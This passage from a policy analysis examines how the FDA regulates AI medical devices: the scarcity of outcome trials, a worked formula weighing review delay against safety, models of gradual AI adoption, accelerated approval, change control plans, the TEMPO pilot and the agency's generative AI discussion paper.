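Few AI devices have the kind of trial that Grennan and Town found valuable for stents. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 12 had a randomised trial and 41 had another study that followed patients forward in time. Researchers tested 193 on existing records, and the FDA's documents do not describe the study design for the other 259. Only 145 of the 505 had results reported by sex, and 117 by age. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found randomised data for six of 691 devices and patient outcomes for three.

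Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, though they classified four of those trials as retrospective. Most of the 34 measured accuracy. Only three evaluated an outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices, and cardiology had 12 for 126.

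The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary did not mention. None of the 34 trials they found is listed as taking place in a single country outside the United States, so they appear to have missed MASAI, the Swedish mammogram trial. Companies also send the FDA test results that they never publish. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 2% of the devices. The study does not compare these devices with ordinary ones, many of which also reach the market without outcome trials.

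Suppose the company tests its wrist-fracture software on 300 stored X-rays, 150 of which show a fracture, and the software finds 140 of them. Its detection rate is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 96%. If the older product does about as well and the FDA clears the new one, the FDA has confirmed that the new software is about as accurate as the older product on images like these. The test cannot show whether doctors who use the software miss fewer fractures, whether it works on another hospital's X-ray machines, or whether patients recover better.

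The finding also gives little assurance if the predicate was never shown to be safe and effective. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the chains of equivalence behind meshes, which support weakened tissue, and identified 11 products that each had more than 100 descendants. Two had been on sale since before the 1976 device law, and the FDA's database had no summary for another six. The summaries of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but no clinical data. Each later mesh could be found equivalent to an earlier one without public evidence that the first mesh in the chain had helped patients. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device surveillance, notes that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, called for ending the 510(k) route because it could not assure safety and effectiveness.

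AI devices have much shorter chains and usually at least some accuracy data, so the mesh case is more a warning about the method than a description of AI devices. But an accurate device does not always benefit patients, as the mammogram-marking programs of the 2000s showed.

### Delay without much safety

Companies pay for the check whether or not it makes devices safer. In a 2010 survey cited by Rogers, 204 mostly young device companies reported an average FDA-related cost of $24 million to bring a product through the 510(k) route, and a delay of ten months. These figures are old, self-reported and cover all kinds of devices, so the cost for a simple AI program today could be much lower.

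The benefits of this spending are harder to determine. Every device in the recall studies had passed the FDA's check, so the studies can compare well-tested devices with poorly tested ones, but not reviewed devices with unreviewed ones. They cannot show how many bad products the FDA turned away, or how many companies tested more carefully because they expected a review. Clearance also limits what a company may claim, which can prevent harm that would never appear in a recall database. So the limited evidence on outcomes does not prove that the review is useless.

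The early recalls nevertheless suggest that the review misses some important faults. A fault that causes a recall within months was often there at launch, and reviewers would probably still have missed it if they had spent longer on the same stored images. Many faults also depend on how people use the device, which a test on stored images cannot show. Companies had recalled 39% of the AI devices with reports of usage problems, compared with 4% of the others.

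A review is therefore most likely to cause delay without adding much safety when a device closely resembles dozens already on sale and the company only has to repeat a familiar accuracy test. Review is worth more for a new use, or for software that acts without a doctor, because nobody yet knows how such devices fail. Better evidence need not take very long to gather, since IDx-DR's trial with ordinary clinic staff and its review together took about 15 months.

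Evidence about deaths or later illness takes much longer. MASAI took about five years to produce its final results, and a software company would normally have replaced the tested version by then. Requiring such a trial before every clearance would add years of delay. Requiring it after launch, for the uses where mistakes do the most harm, would delay patients' access less, but the requirement would work only if the regulator were willing to withdraw a product whose maker never finishes the trial.

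## How to calculate whether a longer review is worth its cost

Whether a regulator should demand a trial as long as MASAI before launch depends on how many deaths the trial would prevent and how many patients would go without a good system in the meantime. A short formula can compare the two if each input has a numerical estimate.

### A rule for waiting

A company has applied to sell a new system, and the regulator can either approve it now or order one more trial. The table lists what the regulator needs to estimate, with invented values.

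| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the system has a dangerous flaw | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that the trial catches the flaw | 0.8 |
| a | Chance that the trial rejects a good system | 0.05 |
| T | Length of the trial, in months | 12 |
| b | Lives a good system saves each month | 10 |
| h | Lives a flawed system costs each month | 50 |
| L | Months before anyone notices the flaw in use | 24 |
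| H | Months over which the regulator counts lives | 60 |

If the regulator approves the system now, a good one saves b lives a month for all H months. A flawed one costs h lives a month for L months, until someone notices and the regulator withdraws it. The expected number of lives saved is

approve now = (1−p)·b·H − p·h·L

If the regulator waits, a good system saves nobody for T months, and nobody afterwards if the trial wrongly rejects it. A flawed system does harm only if the trial misses the flaw:

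wait = (1−p)·(1−a)·b·(H−T) − p·(1−d)·h·L

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

p·d·h·L > (1−p)·b·[T + a(H−T)]

A longer review is worthwhile if the trial prevents more deaths than result from the delay and from the chance of rejecting a good system.

With the values in the table, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 × 24 = 96 and the right side is 0.9 × 10 × (12 + 0.05 × 48) = 129.6, so approving now is better by about 34 lives. Waiting is better if L, the time the flaw would go unnoticed, is more than 32.4 months. At 36 months, for example, the left side is 144. L was large for Vioxx because its victims were hard to tell from other people with heart attacks. Even with L at 24 months, waiting is better if the chance of a flaw is above 13% instead of 10%.

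This result counts against a 12-month trial, but not necessarily against a shorter one. If a three-month trial would catch half of all flaws, with the same 5% chance of rejecting a good system, it would save 60 lives and lose 52.7, so it beats immediate approval. Continuing it for another nine months would save 36 more lives and lose 77 more. In general, a regulator should extend a trial only while the extra flaws caught in the next month would save more lives than the delay would lose. In the example, another month loses 8.55 lives and each percentage point added to d saves 1.2, so the month is worthwhile only if it raises d by more than seven points. Philipson and Sun make the general point that the best level of safety is lower when the losses from late arrival are counted.

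### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies only to products that companies submit, so it ignores those that the prospect of a trial deters. Deterring flawed products saves lives. In the example, approving 100 such systems immediately saves 3,360 more lives than testing them all first, but a flawed system that reaches the market causes 1,200 deaths before anyone notices. If the trial requirement deters three flawed products for every 100 that companies submit, it saves another 3,600 lives, and testing becomes the better choice. But the requirement deters good products too. A good product saves 600 lives over the 60 months, so deterring even one makes immediate approval better again.

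Expensive trials probably do a lot to deter companies from testing bad drugs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calculates whether a company could profit by putting a placebo through two independent trials, the FDA's traditional standard. The placebo would pass both only 0.0625% of the time. The company would lose $49 million on average if approval were worth $1 billion in profit, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. These figures imply that the trials cost about $50 million and that testing a placebo becomes profitable when approval is worth more than about $80 billion. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) likewise concludes that few approved drugs in the $1–10 billion range would be ineffective, but that the standard is too lax for drugs worth $100 billion or more.

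Testing software on stored images does far less to deter developers from submitting useless programs. If such a test cost $100,000 and a useless program had a 5% chance of passing, submitting one would be profitable on average whenever passing would bring in more than $2 million in profit before the cost of the test.

The rule also assumes that everyone who could use the system does so from the first day, whereas medical AI has spread slowly. Slow uptake favours approving now, because a flawed system reaches few patients in its first months, while a delay removes the months of heaviest use, just before the horizon. But flaws also take longer to notice when few people use the system.

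The rule counts only deaths, and it gives the same weight to a death caused by a flawed product as to a death that a good product would have prevented. A regulator can count years of healthy life instead of deaths, or give extra weight to harm it has allowed. Doubling the weight on h in the example would make waiting the better choice.

### Should the bar depend on the disease?

The chances a and d depend partly on how strong a result the regulator demands. A drug trial conventionally succeeds if a useless drug would do as well at most 2.5% of the time, so d is at least 0.975. Researchers typically recruit enough patients to give an effective drug at least an 80% chance of passing, so a is at most 0.2.

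Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that a single threshold for all diseases is a mistake, because the harm done by each error depends on the disease. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing an effective one. An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method, which is Bayesian because it starts from a prior probability that the drug works:

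1. The drug either works by a fixed, modest amount or does nothing except cause side effects. Each is 50% likely.
2. Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). This is an estimate of the average severity of harm from medical treatment, based on American data for 2010.
3. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease. To calculate this, Montazerhodjat and Lo add deaths to years lived with disability, then divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.
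4. The trial has costs of its own. Some participants take a useless drug, and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone.
5. The best trial is the one whose size and pass mark minimise the total expected cost.

The trial produces a score, which is the difference between the treated and untreated groups measured in standard errors. A useless drug scores 0 on average and an effective one scores m. If r is the cost of wrongly rejecting an effective drug divided by the cost of wrongly approving a useless one, then with even odds the best pass mark is

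pass mark = m/2 − ln(r)/m

When the errors are equally harmful, the pass mark is halfway between 0 and m. A deadlier disease raises r, which lowers the pass mark. The table gives the results for six of the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper, with a conventional trial for comparison.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Accepted chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
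| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.15 | 1,936 | 4.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| Conventional trial (90% chance of passing an effective drug) | – | 1,345 | 2.5% |

The 2019 version gives thresholds of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. Of the 25 diseases, 20 get a looser threshold than 2.5% and five get a stricter one. For 22 of the 25, the best trial is larger than the conventional one, because missing an effective drug for a common or deadly disease does so much harm. Adopting the method would therefore probably lengthen many trials, even where it loosened the threshold.

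The numbers depend heavily on the 50% prior. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best threshold would be 51.2%. The same equations give about 11% if 30% work and about 4% if 10% do. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, approves of the FDA's description of the prior as information from before the study, whereas critics of Bayesian methods often object that a prior is only an opinion. The post notes that researchers already use such information to choose the size of ordinary trials. The FDA also sees confidential data from many companies, so it could estimate the prior better than anyone else.

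A more serious problem is that the method equates the harm of rejecting an effective drug with the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would cure it, although step 1 assumes only a modest effect. If an effective drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best threshold would be about 4%.

Loosening the threshold would also change which drugs companies submit. At 27.9%, a company that spent $50 million on trials of an ineffective drug would break even if approval brought in about $180 million in profit, instead of $80 billion. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that if companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and 5% of the ineffective ones pass, at least half of all approved drugs will be ineffective. If 27.9% of the ineffective drugs pass, the share would be at least about 85%.

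Isakov and colleagues are right that the standard of evidence should be lower for deadlier diseases, but their 28% significance threshold for pancreatic cancer is much harder to defend. It would fall to about 4% if we assumed either a 10% prior probability that the drug works or a drug that relieves only a tenth of the disease burden, and below 2% if we assumed both.

### Letting a technology in gradually

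Regulators do not have to choose between a complete ban and full release. Economists have modelled how fast a risky technology should spread when society can learn about it along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, had generative AI in mind. Their argument has five premises:

1. The new technology lets output grow faster than the old one does, and each sector of the economy can adopt it separately.
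2. It may lead to a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy or AI-aided cyberattacks on many industries. They put the chance at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
3. The more capable the technology, the more damage it does. In their example, the damage is one to five times what the sector produces with it.
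4. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back after a disaster. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm students.
5. Society learns about the danger simply as time passes without a disaster, however few sectors have adopted the technology. After 20 quiet years, the 20% chance has fallen to about 8%.

A sector should adopt the technology once today's gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it. Adoption starts slowly, in the least dangerous sectors, and speeds up later. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%.

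When a technology's possible damage would exceed what the technology produces, faster progress slows its full adoption. The possible damage grows with the technology, and so do the future benefits, which makes a short delay matter less by comparison. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster progress speeds adoption.

Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by letting firms in the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and keeping the technology out of the more dangerous sectors until a set date.

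The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the example's assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first. With the other numbers unchanged, a technology that was already more than 25% better would be worth adopting immediately in the least dangerous sectors, though not in the most dangerous ones. Premise 4 matters even more, because if every sector could switch back, each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better.

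Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects premise 5. He assumes that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and that wider use reveals it sooner. For example, a technology might cause harm worth four times its benefit, and a planner might give the next period 90% of the weight of this one. If nobody could learn anything from use, the planner should adopt only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then stop, adopting is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the planner risks only one bad period to learn whether to continue.

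Gans's results depend on how people learn and on whether they can reverse adoption. In the table, an optimist is a planner who would adopt even with no prospect of learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
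| By studying it in a laboratory, or by waiting | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Neither assumption is right for every harm. A test on stored scans can measure how many fractures a program finds, but nobody could have seen the rare heart inflammation caused by Covid-19 vaccines without vaccinating millions of people. Driverless cars had to drive on public roads before anyone could measure their crash rate there.

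*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. A company decides how widely to deploy it and cannot undo what it has deployed. The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is to cap how far the technology can spread in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The company may deploy more slowly than the cap allows, and if even a company that is too willing to take risks holds back, society gains from its caution. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows for this result to hold, but someone still has to decide how high to set the cap.

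Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, instead recommend a decision in two steps. The regulator first chooses between full release and a test on a limited group of users, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. The method works well only if a small test reveals the harms, and it may miss those that appear only when nearly everyone uses the system, such as political polarisation.

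The waiting rule can account for learning during use. In the worked example, the regulator could approve the system now, run the same 12-month trial while people use it, and withdraw the system if it fails. Compared with approving it and never running a trial, this prevents 48 deaths by ending the harm a year sooner but loses 21.6 lives through the chance of withdrawing a good system. The net gain is about 26 lives, whereas waiting for the trial would lose 34. On average, each month of use during the trial saves 9 lives and causes 4 deaths that waiting would have prevented. Waiting would be better only if a flawed system killed more than about 112 people a month, or if the regulator could not withdraw it in practice. Patients may also refuse to join a trial that could deny them a product they can already get.

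### How AI changes the inputs

Developers often replace AI models within months, so a version that passes a long review may be outdated when it arrives. If a version lasts only 18 months, H is 18, and waiting for the 12-month trial leads to 110.7 deaths. A good version loses 68% of its value to the wait, compared with 24% when H was 60. But a flawed version would also be replaced within 18 months, so the trial prevents 84 deaths instead of 96. Approving now still saves more lives than running the trial, though the margin falls from 34 to 27. If the next version inherits the flaw, however, the harm continues and L may be no shorter than before.

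Turnover also gives buyers a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company choosing between full deployment, a small pilot and doing nothing. The pilot becomes more attractive than full deployment when progress is fast and a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. The effect weakens if the company can swap in a new model without rebuilding everything around it. Tewari works at an investment firm and the argument is theoretical, but it suggests that some of the delay in adopting AI would remain even if approval were instant.

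For an update, b is only the improvement over the version people already have, so a delay does less harm than it would for a first product. If an update would save one extra life a month, and the other values stay the same, a 12-month trial is worthwhile when the chance of a new flaw is above 1.5%. If it would save ten a month, the chance has to be above 13%. But if a new version comes out every six months and each one goes through a 12-month trial, the approved version will always be two versions behind the newest.

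Skipping those trials is also risky, because an update can break a system that worked. If each update has a 2% chance of adding a serious flaw and the developer issues four a year, the chance of at least one such flaw within five years is 33%. The original review can't catch flaws that are added later. But once someone notices a flaw, an update can repair every copy within days, so the system goes back to saving lives instead of leaving the market. That makes a wrongful approval less harmful and strengthens the case for approving early.

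The chance that a test catches a flaw, d, may be lower for language models than for older software. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording or format of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. So a model could pass a fixed set of test questions but fail when users phrase them differently. Testing many variations of each question would raise d without necessarily making T much longer, because software can answer thousands of questions in an hour.

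Copies of a model share the same flaws. A careless doctor harms only that doctor's patients, but an error in a widely used model can affect every hospital that runs it, so h grows with the number of users. The rule uses averages, so it gives a 10% chance of 1,200 deaths the same weight as 120 certain deaths. Many people would consider the 10% chance of 1,200 deaths worse, and a regulator who agreed could raise h to reflect that. Shared errors may also be harder to notice, because if every hospital uses the same model, there are no others to compare them with.

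Software can log every input and output at almost no cost, but logs can shorten L only if hospitals link each output to what later happened to the patient and someone checks the results regularly. A log alone shows what the system did, not whether it was right. If a program misses a tumour, the log records a normal result. In the worked example, halving L to 12 months cuts the deaths the trial prevents by half, to 48, which makes the case for approving now much stronger.

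## Faster routes and what each gives up

Several routes let people use a product while its maker is still gathering evidence, or without any federal review. They differ in how much the maker must show first and in what happens if the remaining evidence is late or poor.

| Route | Part of the gap it shortens | What it postpones or drops | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | Evidence time | Proof that patients live longer or feel better | Makers of drugs for serious diseases |
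| Pre-agreed change plan | Review time for updates | FDA review of each update's test results | Makers of devices that need clearance or approval |
| TEMPO pilot | Evidence, review and uptake time | Proof that the device works for its stated use | About 40 American makers of digital devices |
| Narrower definition of a device | Evidence and review time | All evidence the FDA would have required | Makers of wellness products and of some software for doctors |
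| State waiver | Evidence and review time | A trial of how patients fare | Companies that reach an agreement with a state |

### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were pressing for faster access to new drugs. It covers drugs for serious diseases that offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company may apply with evidence about a *surrogate*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

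In 2018, FDA staff reviewed the first 25 years of accelerated approval for cancer drugs. Companies had confirmed the benefit for 51 of 93 approved uses (55%), a median of 3.4 years after approval. Another 37 were not yet confirmed, and five had been removed from the label. The 3.4 years is a rough estimate of how much sooner patients got the drugs that worked. It is probably a little high, because without early approval companies would have had more reason to finish their trials and patients more reason to join them.

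A 2024 study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 cancer drug uses that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still awaiting a decision. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore relied on weaker evidence, often another surrogate measure. For those uses, the FDA dropped the requirement for stronger evidence instead of just postponing it.

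Confirmatory trials often run late. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those 104 had trials past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

A drug with accelerated approval can stay on the market for years after a trial clearly shows that it doesn't work. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial in about 1,700 women found in 2019 that it did not work, but the company contested the withdrawal until 2023. In 2021 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about six uses of immunotherapy drugs whose confirmatory trials had failed, and they voted to keep four of them. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which also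 had accelerated approval, left the market in 2024 because its maker discontinued it, with the confirmatory trial unfinished.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These changes address the main weakness of accelerated approval so far, which is that a company already selling its drug gains little from finishing the trial.

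### Change plans for AI devices

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker update a device within agreed limits without a new submission. Congress authorized these plans in a December 2022 act, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI software two years later.

The maker of the wrist-fracture software might want to retrain it every six months on scans from new models of X-ray machine. Its plan would have three parts. The first describes the changes, and the second gives the method, including where the new images will come from, which held-back set the company will test on, and how accurate an update must be before release. The third explains the risks of the changes and how the method controls them. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original submission. After that, the company can release any update that passes its own test, but must keep the results on file. The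 plan doesn't cover an update that fails the test or would give the software a new use.

The route saves only review time, which is about a month for an update that would otherwise need a Special 510(k) and about five months for one that would need an ordinary 510(k). The company still does the testing, and may do more of it because it has to settle the method in advance. The FDA gives up reviewing each result and relies on the company to apply the agreed test honestly.

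Few makers have used such a plan so far. Counts from the FDA's public summaries suggest that roughly 10–17% of the AI devices authorised in 2024 and 2025 had one, or about 30 devices a year. Many AI products may not need a plan, because a company can already make minor changes on its own judgement and record them internally. Plans also work best when the company knows what it will change, such as when it retrains a model on more scans. They are a poor fit for products built on another company's language model, because the device maker cannot describe or control the next version.

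### The TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for digital devices that help treat chronic disease. The agency uses enforcement discretion to let participants offer their devices for uses it has not authorised, and in return they collect data on how patients fare.

TEMPO can shorten all three parts of the gap because it is tied to payment through Medicare's ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year programme that began in July 2026. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* explains that ACCESS makes recurring payments that depend on whether patients reach measurable health goals. A TEMPO device therefore has a payer from the start, whereas the AI eye test got a billing code only 33 months after its authorisation.

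FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the selection rules:

- The manufacturer must be based in the United States.
- The device must support outpatient treatment, under a clinician's supervision, for a condition in one of four groups. Two cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease at earlier and later stages. The others are chronic musculoskeletal pain, and depression or anxiety.
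- It must not present a potential for serious risk to patients.
- The FDA must not already have authorised it for that use.

The agency plans to take up to about ten manufacturers in each group. It asks candidates for data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and for a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, a much lower standard than proof. It also asks for performance goals, a plan for reporting problems, and a date for filing a 510(k) or other application. The permission covers only patients treated under ACCESS.

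The FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics committees for research. As a partial substitute, ACCESS requires clinics that use a TEMPO device to tell patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data, according to Hogan Lovells.

FDA's digital device pilot opened for statements of interest on 2 January 2026, and FDA (2026) named the glucose-monitor company Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July, 201 days later. That is longer than the median of 151 days for clearing an AI device by 510(k), though FDA had little reason to choose participants long before ACCESS began. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists four participants as of 21 August, about a tenth of the planned places.

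| Company | What the device does | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Uses glucose readings to screen for diabetes and guide behaviour | Reports differ |
| Cadence | Helps clinicians adjust medication for stage 2 high blood pressure | Yes |
| Limbic | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice | Yes |
| SonderMind | Supports treatment of moderate depression or anxiety through a phone app | None reported |

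Becker's lists Cadence and Limbic as using generative AI, but Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* says Dexcom's programme does too. Innolitics considers Limbic's product, Unpacked, the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge. Limbic has the most published evidence of the four, with seven peer-reviewed papers.

The choices stretch the pilot's stated aims. When the FDA launched TEMPO, it referred to "low-acuity" conditions such as prediabetes and back strain. Stage 2 is the more serious grade of high blood pressure, and a wrong dose can cause falls or strokes. Unpacked is for patients with significant depression or anxiety, though a clinician oversees the service and MedTech Dive reports that the company excludes patients with several other conditions. MedTech Dive also describes Limbic as a London company, so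 the requirement to be based in the United States is evidently flexible.

FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) points out an inconsistency in the FDA's position. The agency had been warning, as it did in Whoop's case, that nobody could be sure blood-pressure products were safe and effective without clearance, but it then offered to waive clearance for similar products in the TEMPO pilot. The FDA could reply that TEMPO comes with supervision and data collection, which Whoop's customers did not have. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) complained of scant details and, as its title suggests, saw the pilot as another use of enforcement discretion.

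Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA has not said how long a device may stay in the pilot, what happens if the data are negative or inconclusive, or whether a company could go through it more than once. The firm adds that the agency has strongly preferred prospective trials to data from ordinary use. A company might therefore finish the pilot and still have to run the trial it postponed.

That trial may well be necessary, because the pilot's data will be hard to interpret. People usually start treatment when their blood pressure or depression is worse than normal for them, and many improve over the following months whatever they are given. If 50% of Unpacked's patients improve, nobody can tell how much the software helped without a similar group that did not use it. The FDA's list of requested information includes a statistical plan but does not mention a comparison group. The FDA's *Participant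 Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses.

TEMPO has the same weakness as accelerated approval. The FDA "expects" participants to apply for authorisation eventually, but a company that already has paying patients has less reason to hurry. An advantage over accelerated approval is that TEMPO's exemption covers only one Medicare programme, so a company that wants the rest of the market has to apply.

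### Software that is no longer treated as a device

The FDA can also shorten the delay by deciding that a product needs no review. In January 2026 it revised two guidance documents, one on wellness products and one on software that advises clinicians.

The wellness guidance, which settled Whoop's case, lets some products estimate blood pressure without FDA authorisation. Samsung soon used it to bring the Galaxy Watch's blood-pressure feature to American customers, describing the feature as not intended for medical use. The feature had gone through official review abroad, and Samsung says it validated the feature in clinical studies for regulators in South Korea and the European Union.

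The second document concerns clinical decision support software. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional check the basis for its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly and generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

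The wrist-fracture software remains a device because it analyses images. So does software that gives medical advice directly to patients. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a treatment to the doctor may now not need review, if the doctor can follow the reasons for the suggestion. This could shorten the gap for diagnostic language models more than any faster review would.

Staying outside the device rules also postpones the evidence indefinitely, because the maker doesn't have to give the FDA any data before or after launch. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* reports on two papers in *JAMA* which suggest that low-risk consumer health technology may need more oversight. The rules also influence what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools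 on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies are choosing administrative work, or tools that follow established guidelines, until the agency says what it would require for anything else.

The FDA has been less willing to lift review from AI that is clearly a device. In late 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai petitioned it to exempt several kinds of image-reading software from 510(k). Innolitics (2026) explains that a maker with at least one relevant clearance could then have launched further products without a submission, under stricter controls after sale. Innolitics counted 20 public comments, with six in favour, eight in favour with conditions and six against. The agency reportedly refused the petition.

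The exemption would have saved experienced companies about five months per product, in a field where another review probably adds little. But a company's earlier clearance is weak evidence that its next product will be safe, because most of the AI recalls involved publicly traded companies, which are usually more experienced. Image-reading AI is also much newer than the device types that Rogers found the FDA could safely stop reviewing.

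### The FDA's paper on generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, though it had given "breakthrough" status to a few, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays. Applicants face the same uncertainty about evidence that Stern found for pioneering devices. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, does not propose any change of policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

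*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts devices by risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, and it has four levels. The software may give information, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Software that explains what a blood-pressure reading means is at the first level, software that tells the patient to see a doctor this week is at the second, and software that changes the dose by itself is at the fourth. The second axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Being wrong about a mild rash does less damage than being wrong about chest pain.

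The FDA's other main idea is to assess generative AI somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who pass exams, practise under supervision and face periodic checks. The agency reasons that a chatbot can receive too many different questions for anyone to test them all. A device would first go through reusable benchmark tests of knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour, and the maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting. The maker could do this by running the software silently alongside real care and comparing its answers with the doctors', by using actors as patients, or by carrying out a full prospective study.

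The analogy with licensing doctors is useful up to a point. A licensing exam can be short because examiners know much about how people who pass it will behave, whereas a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. But software, unlike a doctor, can retake the exam every week at almost no cost. The trial of doctors using GPT-4 showed that the clinical step is essential.

Another proposal covers models that device makers do not control. The developer of a language model could voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about the model, and companies that build on it could rely on that file. Drug regulators already do something similar for ingredients. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared the arrangement to a gel capsule maker sharing its recipe with the agency but not with the drug company.

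The most important question for delay is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This trade is close to approving now and testing during use, the option that did best in the worked example of the waiting rule. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also criticises the paper for not explaining how makers should set the design requirements that pass marks would be based on.

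The agency had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, when RAPS's *GenAI* summarised them. Commenters disagreed most sharply about how to use the risk scheme and who should do the monitoring.

Industry wants the scheme to guide what evidence a device needs without deciding its legal class. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that the line between giving information and directing action is unclear. If a small difference in wording moved a product into a much stricter category, companies would design around the line instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. The objection to the name is fair, but the FDA already intends to judge each device against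 its intended use.

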